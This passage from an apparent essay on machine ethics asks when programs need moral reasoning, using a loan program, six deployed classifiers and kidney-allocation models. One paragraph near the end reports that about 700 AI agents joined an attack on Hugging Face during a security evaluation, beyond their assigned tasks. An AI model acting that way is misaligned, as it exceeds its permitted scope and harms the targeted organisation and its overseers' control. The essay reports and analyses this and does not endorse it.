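Three years after the critique, Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, took a position between the extremes. They agree that a toaster needs only to be safe, and they reject the claim that no machine needs more than that. In their view, a machine may need moral reasoning in three kinds of case:

- Inaction would allow harm. A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it won't pull anyone out either.
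- The safety of one person conflicts with that of another, as when a robotic triage nurse has too little medicine for everyone.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine that would help him.

They add the condition that leaving the judgement to people must be impossible, too slow, or otherwise inefficient or inappropriate.

In Fossa's example of safety conflicting with another value, a very ill woman of sound mind decides to stop eating, and her care robot goes on feeding her without hurting her physically. The robot is safe, but many people would think it was doing something terrible. This shows that van Wynsberghe and Robbins can't offer safety as a complete alternative to moral reasoning, but it doesn't show that the robot has to reason. Its designers could give it the rule "stop if she refuses". The difficulty is that somebody has to decide whether the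 rule applies when she refuses while confused, or refuses lunch but not water.

Restricting where people use machines also has drawbacks, since it may make one machine safer but people less safe overall. Robbins later developed the idea of such restrictions under the name "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a box, so it can't hit anyone in the kitchen as a humanoid robot might. For self-driving cars, the box would be a zone with special signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan reply that people everywhere else would be left with human drivers, who may be more dangerous. Cars inside the zone could also break down in front of one another, and people or animals could get in.

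### Both sides and the loan program

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would say that the loan program has moral stakes but no moral role, because the bank's staff chose its cut-off. This seems right, but their word "safe" doesn't fit the case well. A program that refuses someone who missed a payment because she was in hospital is unfair, but it would be odd to call it unsafe. The bank could correct this by asking about hospital stays on the form and having the program disregard payments missed during them. The alternative to moral reasoning is therefore good design, which includes more than safety.

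The result of Fossa's test depends on how one describes the task. Comparing a score with 0.20 requires no moral agency, since a clerk could do it from a list. But a loan officer who reads a whole application may also decide whether an applicant's excuse is good enough. If the bank replaces her with the loan program, nobody makes that judgment any more. This is Fossa's option of leaving the moral side of a task unaddressed. Automating a person's job can eliminate the person's moral role instead of transferring it, which may be worse for applicants than a clumsy attempt to automate that role.

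The loan refusal resembles Formosa and Ryan's cases because the interests of the bank and the applicant conflict. It doesn't meet their further condition, that there is no time to ask a person, since a loan application can usually wait a day for someone to read it. Formosa and Ryan say that a car in an emergency meets this condition and so must make its own moral choice. But people may have made the moral judgement in advance, since the manufacturer may have had years to decide what the car should do.

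Their simplest example of a machine that represents ethics explicitly is a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if it can't avoid a crash, swerves into the lane with fewer, because this maximises happiness. By that standard, the bank could easily turn the loan program into an explicit ethical agent. Suppose its staff value the total harm of a wrongful refusal at 3 and of a default at 12, which gives the cut-off of 0.20. They could remove the cut-off and have the program compare expected harms instead. For the woman with a score of 0.27, the expected harm is 0.73 × 3 = 2.19 for refusing and 0.27 × 12 = 3.24 for lending, so the program still refuses her. Every other applicant would also get the same answer as before, so if this counts as moral reasoning, a bank can add moral reasoning to a program without changing the outcome for anybody.

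### Cars that follow other people's moral judgements

*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) takes the case for judging in advance furthest. Like van Wynsberghe and Robbins, Evans and colleagues oppose machines that imitate human moral reasoning. In their view, computers can't make ethical decisions because they manipulate symbols without understanding them. This claim is disputed, especially for language models, but their practical proposal doesn't depend on it.

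Evans and colleagues also think that machine ethics still has work to do, and they use the example of a coffee machine to explain why. Unlike the ones in van Wynsberghe and Robbins's hospital, it takes no coins or orders. People stand in front of it, and its program determines whether they get coffee. Someone notices that it serves young men and never old women. The machine doesn't represent age or sex and has no view about either, but its behaviour still looks discriminatory. Evans and colleagues conclude that when a machine acts without a command, its designers have to limit what it can do to people. This responds to the half of the dilemma according to which machines without a moral role are nothing new.

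They divide this work into two parts. Structural ethics covers matters such as privacy and transparency. Tactical ethics covers what a machine should do when it can't satisfy everybody. For instance, the coffee machine might have one dose of sugar left when a thirsty customer and someone with dangerously low blood sugar both want it. Structural ethics would require the machine's makers to disclose how it distributes sugar, but couldn't determine who should get the last dose.

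For cars, Evans and colleagues propose what they call the Ethical Valence Theory. Every road user has a claim to safety, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each claim also gets a weight, or valence, that reflects what the public finds acceptable, such as extra protection for children. A rule called a profile then determines how the car balances the claims. When every option leads to a collision, the car estimates the harm to each person as

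harm = vulnerability × change in speed

and averages it over the possible outcomes according to their probabilities.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a pedestrian's vulnerability is 0.05 and a passenger's is 0.01. If the car brakes in a straight line, it will hit the pedestrian and change her speed by 30 km/h, for a harm of 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. If it swerves into a parked lorry, the passenger's speed will change by either 40 or 20 km/h with equal probability, for an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. One profile protects the person with the highest valence unless the risk to the passenger is severe. If the pedestrian has the higher valence and "severe" means an expected harm above 0.5, the car swerves. At twice the speed, the passenger's expected harm would be 0.6, so the car would brake in a straight line.

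People make all the moral choices in this example before the car leaves the factory, when they decide the valences, the profile and what counts as "severe". One version also forbids the car to break traffic law or drive onto the pavement, partly because bystanders shouldn't suffer for a danger they didn't help create. The loan program already works in much the same way, with its cut-off serving as a crude profile.

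Relying on public opinion creates a problem for the proposal. Evans and colleagues warn against ranking people by popularity, yet they list gender among the criteria that could affect a valence. It is hard to think of a good reason for a car to protect women more than men, or the reverse, even if most people wanted it to. Someone would have to decide which public expectations the designers should ignore.

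Formosa and Ryan would probably call the finished car an explicit ethical agent, since it does more than their pedestrian-counting car. Evans and colleagues would deny that it is one. Both sides could agree about every line of the code, so this part of the disagreement is about what to call the car.

### What moral reasoning might add

We can make the distinction depend less on wording by asking which moral problems people can't solve in advance. Cave and colleagues point out that moral reasoning isn't sufficient for acceptable behaviour, since people often reason morally and still behave badly. It isn't always necessary, either. An automated factory may have to manage very complicated processes, but if the only moral concern is to shut the machines down when someone walks in, one rule is enough. The difficult part is factual, as it is with their insulin monitor.

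They argue that moral reasoning becomes important where there is "moral complexity". This requires that ethicists can't state a general rule that specifies exactly what to do, and that the machine can face an open-ended range of morally different situations, which designers therefore can't list. One source they mention is the need to weigh false positives against false negatives, and the loan program's cut-off sets that balance. But they make an exception where people can specify every situation beforehand. The loan program's inputs are three numbers, and the bank has decided what to do for every combination of them.

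The bank achieved this simplicity by ignoring why applicants miss payments. They may have been in hospital, a former partner may have run up debts in their name, or the bank itself may have made a mistake. The bank can add a box for each excuse it thinks of, but it will never think of them all, and some will be only partly good. To take these into account, it needs either a person or a machine that can judge excuses it has never seen before. Scheutz's point about unforeseen situations is persuasive here, although it applies to only part of the bank's work and a loan officer could do that part.

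Cave and colleagues discuss four motives for giving machines moral reasoning, and better decisions are only one of them. Another is that a machine that can give its moral reasons would fit better into human life, where people ask one another for reasons and demand apologies. In their example, doctors can judge a system that recommends patients for one cancer treatment by how many patients die or fall ill. But a system that managed all the treatment in a hospital would have to decide which patients come first, and doctors couldn't judge those decisions by survival figures alone. Similarly, the bank can check its forecasts against defaults, but it can't tell from default rates whether its refusals were fair.

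The remaining motives are about improving people's own moral thinking. Moral reasoning software might point out to a diner that ordering steak is inconsistent with his concern about the climate, and trying to program an ethical theory might force philosophers to make it clearer. Neither benefit requires putting the software in charge of anything. Winfield, who builds ethical robots to find out whether they can be built, accepts that such machines aren't inevitable and is sceptical about using them in the real world. He could continue this work under van Wynsberghe and Robbins's moratorium, which covers only commercial products.

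Cave and colleagues set four risks against these motives:

- **Failure and corruption.** A machine may reason from false premises, or someone may tamper with it. In Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield reports that changing less than one line of code was enough to make an ethical robot aggressive.
- **The spread of one set of values.** If reasonable people disagree, one widely used program could impose its makers' answer on everyone.
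- **Machines with moral claims of their own.** The abilities that let a machine reason morally might also give people duties towards it, such as a duty not to switch it off.
- **Loss of human responsibility.** People who leave moral decisions to machines may get worse at making them, and may stop feeling responsible for them.

Only the risk about machines' own claims is specific to machines with sophisticated abilities. If a hundred banks bought the same loan program with the same cut-off, they would spread one view about defaults and refusals without any moral reasoning in the software. A loan officer could also lose her skills if the program handled the easy applications and referred only the difficult ones, because she would get less of the practice that prepares people for difficult cases. These two risks give the bank reason to be careful about automation in general, not specifically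 about a machine that considers excuses.

### Three ways to be relevant to machine ethics

Much of this dispute arises because people have different things in mind when they say that a system raises questions for machine ethics.

| Why the system is relevant | Who uses this sense | The loan program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its outputs have moral stakes | Scheutz and the Andersons, as the starting point of their arguments; Evans and colleagues, for machines that act without a command | Yes |
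| People have given it a moral role | Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, in their dilemma; Fossa | No, while people set the cut-off and decide what counts as an excuse |
| It reasons about ethics | Formosa and Ryan; Rosas; Cave and colleagues, for machine ethics in the narrow sense | No |

A system can have a moral role without reasoning about ethics. If a bank asks a language-model agent to decide which applicants deserve a second chance, the agent has a moral role even if it picks the people who wrote the longest letters. Conversely, a laboratory program that weighs patients' health against their autonomy in textbook cases is reasoning about ethics, but it has no moral role because the cases affect nobody.

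The Andersons complain that the phrase "moral role" is ambiguous. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that the operator who takes an emergency call both makes the decision and holds all the responsibility for it. But one party can make a decision while another is responsible for it. For example, the Andersons want machines to make ethical decisions, but they would blame the designers and builders if the machines behaved badly.

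The sense of "morally loaded choice" we use determines which machines get attention. Poulsen and colleagues leave out Moor's ethical-impact agents because, they argue, such machines can't make moral decisions. Their criterion would exclude the coffee machine that never serves old women, which Evans and colleagues use to show why machine ethics is needed.

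## Deployed classifiers tested against the definition

The loan program is an invented example with three inputs. Real classifiers have more inputs and messier labels, and some have a public record of mistakes. Six are useful here because each meets a different mix of the conditions: a spam filter, the emergency-call program Corti, a child-welfare screening tool, the reoffending score COMPAS, a classifier for illegal images, and the program that estimates the ages of ChatGPT's users. For each, we can ask what it sorts and how, whom it can harm or help, what alternatives it has, whether its features are reasons for its output, who sets the cut-off, and whether people have given it a moral role.

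The classifiers hardly differ on the question of alternatives, though they differ a good deal on the other questions. Each can produce at least two outputs, and which one it produces depends on the input and a rule fixed in training. On List's account of free will, none of them chooses, because describing them as agents with goals explains nothing that the rule doesn't.

### A spam filter

A spam filter sorts email into wanted and unwanted. Its labels come largely from users, who report some messages as spam and move others out of the spam folder. The programmer Paul Graham popularised a simple version in his essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002). His filter counted how often each word appeared in his spam and in his other mail, then combined the most telling words in a new message into a probability that it was spam. The message went in the spam folder if that probability was above 0.9.

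A cut-off of 0.9 is right if sending a good message to the spam folder, a false positive, is nine times as bad as seeing a piece of spam. Graham also counted every word in his good mail twice to make false positives rarer, so the score already reflected some of that value judgement. Today's filters are much more complicated, but the email provider still decides how to balance the two errors.

Most misfiled messages don't matter, and a few matter a great deal. Google said in 2015 that less than 0.05% of wanted mail ended up in Gmail's spam folder. Suppose that a provider has 50 million users who each get 20 wanted messages a day, and that it misfiles 0.05% of them. Suppose also that one misfiled message in 10,000 is something like a court date or a job offer, which the recipient doesn't find in time and suffers serious harm from missing. Then:

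misfiled messages per day = 1,000,000,000 × 0.0005 = 500,000

serious harms per day = 500,000 × 0.0001 = 50

That is more than 18,000 serious harms a year. But the chance that a given wanted message leads to one is 0.0005 × 0.0001, or one in 20 million, and an average user could expect to wait about 2,700 years for such a harm.

The 18,000 harms are the sum of what happens to individual messages, so the filter's moral stakes come from its single outputs, even though each output seems to have almost none. The filter and its outputs differ in what people can decide about them. Nobody at the company considers the message with the court date, but somebody does consider the cut-off. Suppose a different cut-off would halve the number of misfiled messages but show every user one more piece of spam a week. It would prevent about 9,000 serious harms a year and let through 2.6 billion extra pieces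 of spam. If each takes two seconds to delete, users would spend about 160 hours deleting spam for every serious harm prevented. Many people would think that worthwhile, and whether it is worthwhile is plainly a moral question, though it never comes up for a single email.

Some harms exist only when a system's decisions are taken together. In 2022, researchers at North Carolina State University reported that during the 2020 American election Gmail had sent a much larger share of emails from right-wing candidates to spam than from left-wing ones, while Outlook and Yahoo leaned the other way. Losing one fundraising email hardly hurts a campaign, but losing most of them might. In August 2025, Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, warned Google's parent company about partisan filtering. Google replied that its filters use signals such as whether people mark a message as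 spam, and apply them to all senders alike. Both could be right about the facts, since a filter can produce a partisan pattern without using any political feature.

The filter has no moral role in its ordinary work, because whether a message is unwanted is up to the person who receives it.

### Corti

Someone in cardiac arrest needs chest compressions within minutes. An emergency dispatcher who recognises the arrest can tell the caller how to give compressions. The software Corti monitors the call and alerts the dispatcher to a suspected arrest. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes one neural network that turns the speech into text and a second that classifies the text, without giving any explanation.

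Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested the program in a randomised trial in Copenhagen, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. The program recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second and flagged the call if the probability passed a preset threshold. A random number generator then determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert.

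The main comparison covered 654 flagged calls that really were cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't. The difference could easily be chance (P = 0.15), and recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. The trial was designed to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit.

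This is disappointing given how the model did on its own. It processed 169,049 calls, including 1,110 confirmed arrests:

| | Dispatchers | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Share of other calls correctly left unflagged | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Share of flagged calls that were arrests | 55.8% | 17.8% |

Part of the explanation is that the model and the dispatchers tended to recognise the same cardiac arrests. Without any alert, dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the model had flagged, but only 77.5% of all arrests. False alarms probably mattered too, because more than four in five alerts were false and a dispatcher who ignored one was usually right. Still, dispatchers missed 22 arrests with an alert on the screen.

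Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. Whether this is worth it depends on how many of those 54 patients would survive and who else would wait longer for help. The people who set the threshold had to take some view of this, even if only implicitly.

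The words in an emergency call, such as "He isn't breathing," can be excellent reasons to suspect cardiac arrest and start compressions. But the program doesn't explain its alerts, so nobody can tell from an alert whether those words or some other phrase the caller used triggered it.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use Corti as their example of a machine that works where lives are at stake but has no moral role. The trial supports them, perhaps more strongly than the program's makers would like, because the dispatchers kept so much control that the alerts made no detectable difference. The danger would be greater if dispatchers came to treat a blank screen as a sign that nothing was wrong. The trial couldn't test this, because dispatchers didn't know whether the model was running unless an alert appeared. (Corti, the Danish company that makes the program, has since expanded into software that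 drafts clinicians' notes.)

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool produces the score that staff in Allegheny County overruled more often when it was faulty. According to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, call screeners and their supervisors have used the tool since August 2016 to help decide how to respond to reports about children. It doesn't screen allegations of abuse or severe neglect, which the county has to investigate anyway, as the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* explains.

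The tool gives a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that the county will remove a child from home within two years. Like the British medical school's program, it learns from officials' past decisions, so it can reproduce any tendency they had to remove children too readily from some kinds of families.

A child can suffer badly if a screener wrongly dismisses a report. An unnecessary investigation also does harm, since a parent may spend months afraid of losing her children. The tool forecasts removal partly from the family's history in county records, such as earlier welfare reports and time in jail. A father's jail term eight years ago may improve the forecast, but it is a much weaker reason to send an investigator than what the caller saw last night. The ACLU auditors argue that design choices in the tool can work as policy decisions, and the choice of these features is a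 good example.

Caseworkers make a similar complaint. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of discussions among child welfare staff. The staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on history and particular risk factors and had no information about the context. They rarely changed a decision to fit the score, but they did not object in principle to using one. In effect, they were distinguishing features that predict an outcome from features that are reasons for a decision.

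The findings on race appear to conflict. Medical Xpress (2022) reported a study which found that if the tool had acted alone and screened in a similar share of calls, it would have recommended investigating two-thirds of the Black children reported and about half of the others. But Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) found that disparities between Black and white children in screening decisions and removals from home fell after the county introduced the tool.

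Both studies can be right because they make different comparisons. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the gap between Black and white children was 12 percentage points when screeners worked unaided, is 8 when they use the tool, and would be 17 if the tool worked alone. The tool's own decisions would then be more unequal than the screeners', but using it would still have made the screeners' decisions less unequal, because they accept some of its corrections and reject others.

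Two of the three researchers on the 2026 paper, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, helped design the tool, which is a reason to look for other evidence. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) reaches similar conclusions, but the county commissioned it. More usefully, the evaluation reports that its findings agree closely with those of a randomised trial of a similar model in Colorado. Even so, a smaller gap between groups doesn't show that the county is investigating the right families.

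Officially, staff decide the moral question of whether to intrude on a family. But for the highest scores, investigation is the default and a supervisor has to approve any exception. The tool plays a larger part in those cases than Corti does, because someone has to justify departing from the default.

### COMPAS

COMPAS uses criminal records and a long questionnaire to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another offence. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old in Florida. She and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, worth $80 in total, and dropped them when a woman ran after them. COMPAS rated Borden, who is Black, as high risk, but she was not charged with anything new in the next two years.

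The journalists compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county with their records over the following two years. Their best-known findings were these:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-risk rating among people with no new offence | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Lower-risk rating among people with a new offence | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a rating meant about the same for both groups. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to have a new offence recorded. Northpointe's calculations and the ones it was responding to were both correct.

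The reason lies in how the rates depend on one another. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, v the share of higher-risk ratings that turn out to be right, and m the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. The correct higher-risk ratings are then p × (1 − m) of the whole group. For every v correct ratings there are 1 − v wrong ones, so the wrong ones are p × (1 − m) × (1 − v)/v of the group. Dividing by the share who don't reoffend gives

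false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in 2017. In the journalists' data, p was about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If, in both groups, COMPAS had been right in 60% of its higher-risk ratings and had missed 40% of reoffenders, its false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. If the groups differ in p, an imperfect tool with the same v and m for both can't also have equal false positive rates.

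The figures for p are not fully reliable. The economist Matias Barenstein showed in 2019 that the journalists had kept too many reoffenders in their data, which made reoffending look more common than it was. The correction hardly changes the false positive rates. A more basic problem is that the data record arrests and charges, so p partly measures how closely the police watch each group.

Nobody seriously disputes the formula any more, but people still disagree about which kind of equality matters, and surveys of the public haven't settled it. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, mention earlier research in which people preferred bail algorithms with equal false positive rates. In their own bail experiment, participants rated an algorithm that favours historically marginalised groups.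 Those from racial minorities rated it about as well as one that treats everyone alike, while those from the majority rated it about as badly as one that favours the privileged.

It can also be unclear who sets a cut-off, as with COMPAS. The journalists counted scores of 5 and above as higher risk because Northpointe, the company now called Equivant, labels them medium or high. Judges don't have to use that cut-off, and two judges may react quite differently to a 6. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges may consider a score but mustn't let it determine the sentence. American courts and prisons have continued to use the tool.

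Whether the features COMPAS uses count as reasons depends on the question the judge is asking. In 2018, the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid matched COMPAS's accuracy, about 65%, with a simple model that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Youth raises the predicted risk because young people reoffend more, but in sentencing it usually counts in a defendant's favour. A judge who lengthens a 19-year-old's sentence because of a high score may therefore be treating the defendant's age as a reason for a harsher sentence without noticing. The score has no moral role as long as it is used only to estimate risk, but it can acquire one if a judge uses it to decide what the defendant deserves.

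### A classifier for illegal images

Technology companies look for images of child sexual abuse partly by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of images already known to the police. That method can't find new images, so in 2018 Google introduced a classifier that can.

The journalist Kashmir Hill described one of the mistakes made by Google's system in the *New York Times* in August 2022. A father in San Francisco, whom she calls Mark, noticed in February 2021 that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs ahead of a video consultation, and his phone automatically copied them to his Google account. The system flagged them, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. Mark lost his email, his phone number and the photographs of his son's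 first years.

The output was wrong although the features were reasonable, since a photograph of a child's genitals is a good reason for suspicion. This one was innocent because Mark had taken it at a nurse's request. The classifier had no information about that request, just as the loan program had none about the hospital stay. Google says that its staff review flagged images before reporting them, so the request was hidden from people too. Adding a person to the process doesn't help much if she sees only what the program saw.

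This classifier comes closer to a moral role than Corti does. Corti tries to detect a medical fact, that a patient's heart has stopped, but whether a photograph is abusive can depend on why someone took it. Errors in either direction can also do very serious harm. A missed image, for example, may leave a child with an abuser.

Companies can change the cut-off for such programs. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would require more confidence before automatically removing many kinds of content from Facebook and Instagram, because it estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals might be mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would catch "less bad stuff" as a result. A few months later, Meta reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States, and slightly more bullying and violent content on Facebook. These changes are what one would expect from raising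 a cut-off, though the figures are Meta's own.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would estimate which ChatGPT users are under 18, and introduced the system in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including the account's age, the times of day it is used, and the user's stated age. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation. If the model predicts that a user is a minor, the account moves to ChatGPT for Teens, a version launched in August 2026 that limits content such as violent role-play and advice on extreme dieting.

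These features are evidence only of a person's age. Being 13 is a reason to shield someone from violent stories, and people at OpenAI made that judgement when they designed the teen version. Being online at four in the afternoon is not in itself a reason to do so. The classifier determines who gets an adult's freedom, but it has no moral role in this arrangement.

OpenAI says that it defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident about a user's age. In terms of the cut-off formula, it treats exposing a teenager as worse than restricting an adult. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version can prove her age by giving a selfie or a government ID to an outside company, Persona, which deletes it within seven days. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes frustrated adults who were stuck in the teen version and saw this check as an invasion of privacy. A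 14-year-old in the adult version isn't asked to prove his age and may be happy to stay there, so OpenAI will learn much more from complaints about wrongly restricted adults than about wrongly exposed teenagers.

Sherwood News relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, which would give them the adult version. When the report appeared, OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with sexual content, which its own mental health advisers opposed. Adding that mode would make each of those errors more serious, even if the classifier stayed the same.

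The most recent test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). Its researchers registered accounts as adults and then behaved like teenagers. According to The Indian Express's *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*, they sent 982 prompts over a week about topics such as middle school, puberty and homework, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but no account moved to the teen version. Evidently, the program that writes the replies doesn't set the account's category.

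The classifier seems to fail the test of changing one fact and watching the output, since a user's statement that she is 13 is about the best reason there could be for treating her as a minor. But the testers saw only the category and not the score. The statement may have raised the score without taking it past the cut-off, especially as the accounts' other signals came from adults at work. The test shows that a determined tester can stay in the adult version, but it doesn't measure how often real teenagers do. OpenAI has disputed the institute's methods, though its complaint in KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) is mainly about a separate test of alerts to parents. The institute gets some funding from companies whose products it evaluates.

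Correct classification also matters less if the teen version doesn't protect anyone. On matched prompts that called for crisis resources, 33% of replies referred the user to a hotline before the launch, and 23% did after it. If that pattern holds outside the test, a distressed teenager might be slightly better off with the version OpenAI considers less safe.

### Comparing the six

The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, during an OpenAI security evaluation, were unlike any of these programs. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part, and that agents gave reasons for joining even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to meet the conditions about harm and reasons, and plausibly List's version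 of voluntariness, although Himma and Véliz would say that nothing without conscious experience chooses anything.

The six classifiers compare as follows:

| System | What it sorts | Who can be harmed or helped | Alternatives | Are its features reasons? | Who sets the cut-off | Moral role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam filter | Wanted and unwanted email | Recipients and senders, very rarely but in large numbers | Inbox or spam folder | Only for thinking a message unwanted | The email provider | No |
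| Corti | Emergency calls | A patient whose heart may have stopped | Alert or no alert | Often good ones, but it gives no explanation | The people who deployed it | No |
| Allegheny tool | Reports about children | Children and parents | Scores from 1 to 20 | Some are, but others only predict | The county | Partly, for the highest scores |
| COMPAS | Defendants | Defendants and possible victims | Scores from 1 to 10 | For a forecast, but not always for a sentence | The seller, then each judge | Not officially |
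| Image classifier | Uploaded images | Abused children and innocent users | Flag or no flag | Yes, but the purpose is missing | The company | Partly, with human reviewers |
| Age prediction | Accounts | Teenagers and adults | Teen or adult version | Only for an estimate of age | OpenAI | No |

All six classifiers can harm or help other people, and none chooses voluntarily on List's account, so those two conditions don't distinguish them. They differ in the last three columns, and the differences don't follow the size of the stakes. Every call Corti flags is a matter of life and death, but Corti has no moral role because it answers a medical question and a dispatcher acts on the answer. A program gets closer to a moral role when its label depends on judging what someone did or why, as with the photographs, or when people start from its output and have to justify departing from it, as with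 the highest scores in Allegheny County.

Human review roughly follows the stakes of a single case. Dispatchers, screeners and judges review scores before acting on them, whereas email and age categories mostly change without review. That is sensible when each error is small and easy to correct, but less so when a misfiled email leads to a missed court date, or when the account of a 13-year-old in crisis is classified as an adult's.

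## Learning moral verdicts from labelled examples

The six classifiers sort emails, calls, people and pictures, and humans decide what should be done as a result. Engineers can also train a classifier on labels that are themselves moral verdicts, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. With enough of these labels, the classifier might learn to answer moral questions without anyone programming an ethical theory into it.

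### A small kidney example

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and several patients who need it. Its engineers could follow four steps to build a program that chooses the recipient, much as the bank did to build the loan program.

1. They describe each patient by two features: whether he is 70 or 30, and whether he drank heavily before he fell ill.
2. They collect verdicts by showing pairs of patients to 100 people and asking who should get the kidney. Of these, 80 prefer a 30-year-old light drinker to a 70-year-old light drinker, and 75 prefer him to a 30-year-old heavy drinker.
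3. They fit a function. It gives each patient a total z, and predicts the share of people who would choose patient A over patient B as 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_A − z_B))). This is the loan formula applied to the difference between two totals. It matches the verdicts if being 70 lowers z by 1.39 and heavy drinking lowers it by 1.10.
4. They apply it to a pair that nobody has judged, a 30-year-old heavy drinker and a 70-year-old light drinker. The totals differ by 0.29, so the formula predicts that 57% of people would choose the younger man, and he gets the kidney.

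The engineers also made moral choices. They recorded only two features, so a patient's three small children can't affect the verdict, and they set the cut-off at 50%, so a bare majority decides.

### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Many patients have a relative who would give them a kidney but whose blood type doesn't match theirs. In a kidney exchange, two or more of these patient-donor pairs swap donors. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that gives the most people a kidney, and sometimes several sets tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used the public's verdicts to choose between the tied sets.

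The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, which features of patients a kidney policy should and should not consider. Eighty were in favour of considering age, 53 behaviour that affects health, and 44 general health. Only 18 favoured the next feature, whether a patient had dependants, so the researchers kept the first three. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which may explain part of its lead.

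Another 289 people judged every possible pair of eight imaginary patients, giving 8,092 verdicts. Each patient was 30 or 70, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. The researchers fitted a score to each patient with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the formula above with each score equal to e^z. One version let each patient's score vary freely, and the other calculated it from one weight per feature.

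| Patient | Score fitted freely | Score from three weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30, light drinker, no cancer | 1 | 1 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, no cancer | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 0.011 | 0.012 |
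| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

(The published table seems to list the last column against the wrong rows. In the order given here, the scores fit the model, because each drawback always multiplies a patient's score by the same amount.)

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the solutions that achieve this number, it picks the one with the highest total score. It never gives up a transplant to help a higher-scoring patient, because the researchers had no verdicts on whether two patients of one kind matter more than three of another.

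In simulations of five years of matching, the ordinary and adapted algorithms both matched about 62% of pairs, but the adapted one matched the most popular kind of patient nearly twice as often as the least popular. Nearly all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, such as those in which the patient has blood type O. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the results hardly changed. So a narrowly preferred kind of patient may get much the same advantage as an overwhelmingly preferred one.

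Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and don't recommend using their weights. They think a real exchange should consult patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff.

### Correcting verdicts for ignorance and bias

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) cites a transplant surgeon who said his hospital once woke him at 3 a.m. to choose which of his patients would get a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. A program trained on verdicts like his would learn his mistakes along with his values.

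Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore want to predict what people would say if they were informed, rational and impartial. Their method starts much like the kidney exchange study. Researchers ask people which features should and shouldn't matter, tidy up the list and check it with new participants. They then present patients whose features conflict, and participants may toss a coin instead of choosing. The researchers fit a model to each person's verdicts and correct it for three kinds of error:

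- **Bias.** They leave out features that participants themselves reject, such as race. Since postcodes can reveal race indirectly, they also compare the chances of Black and white patients who are otherwise alike, and adjust the model if these differ.
- **Ignorance.** They give participants different amounts of information and measure how much their verdicts change.
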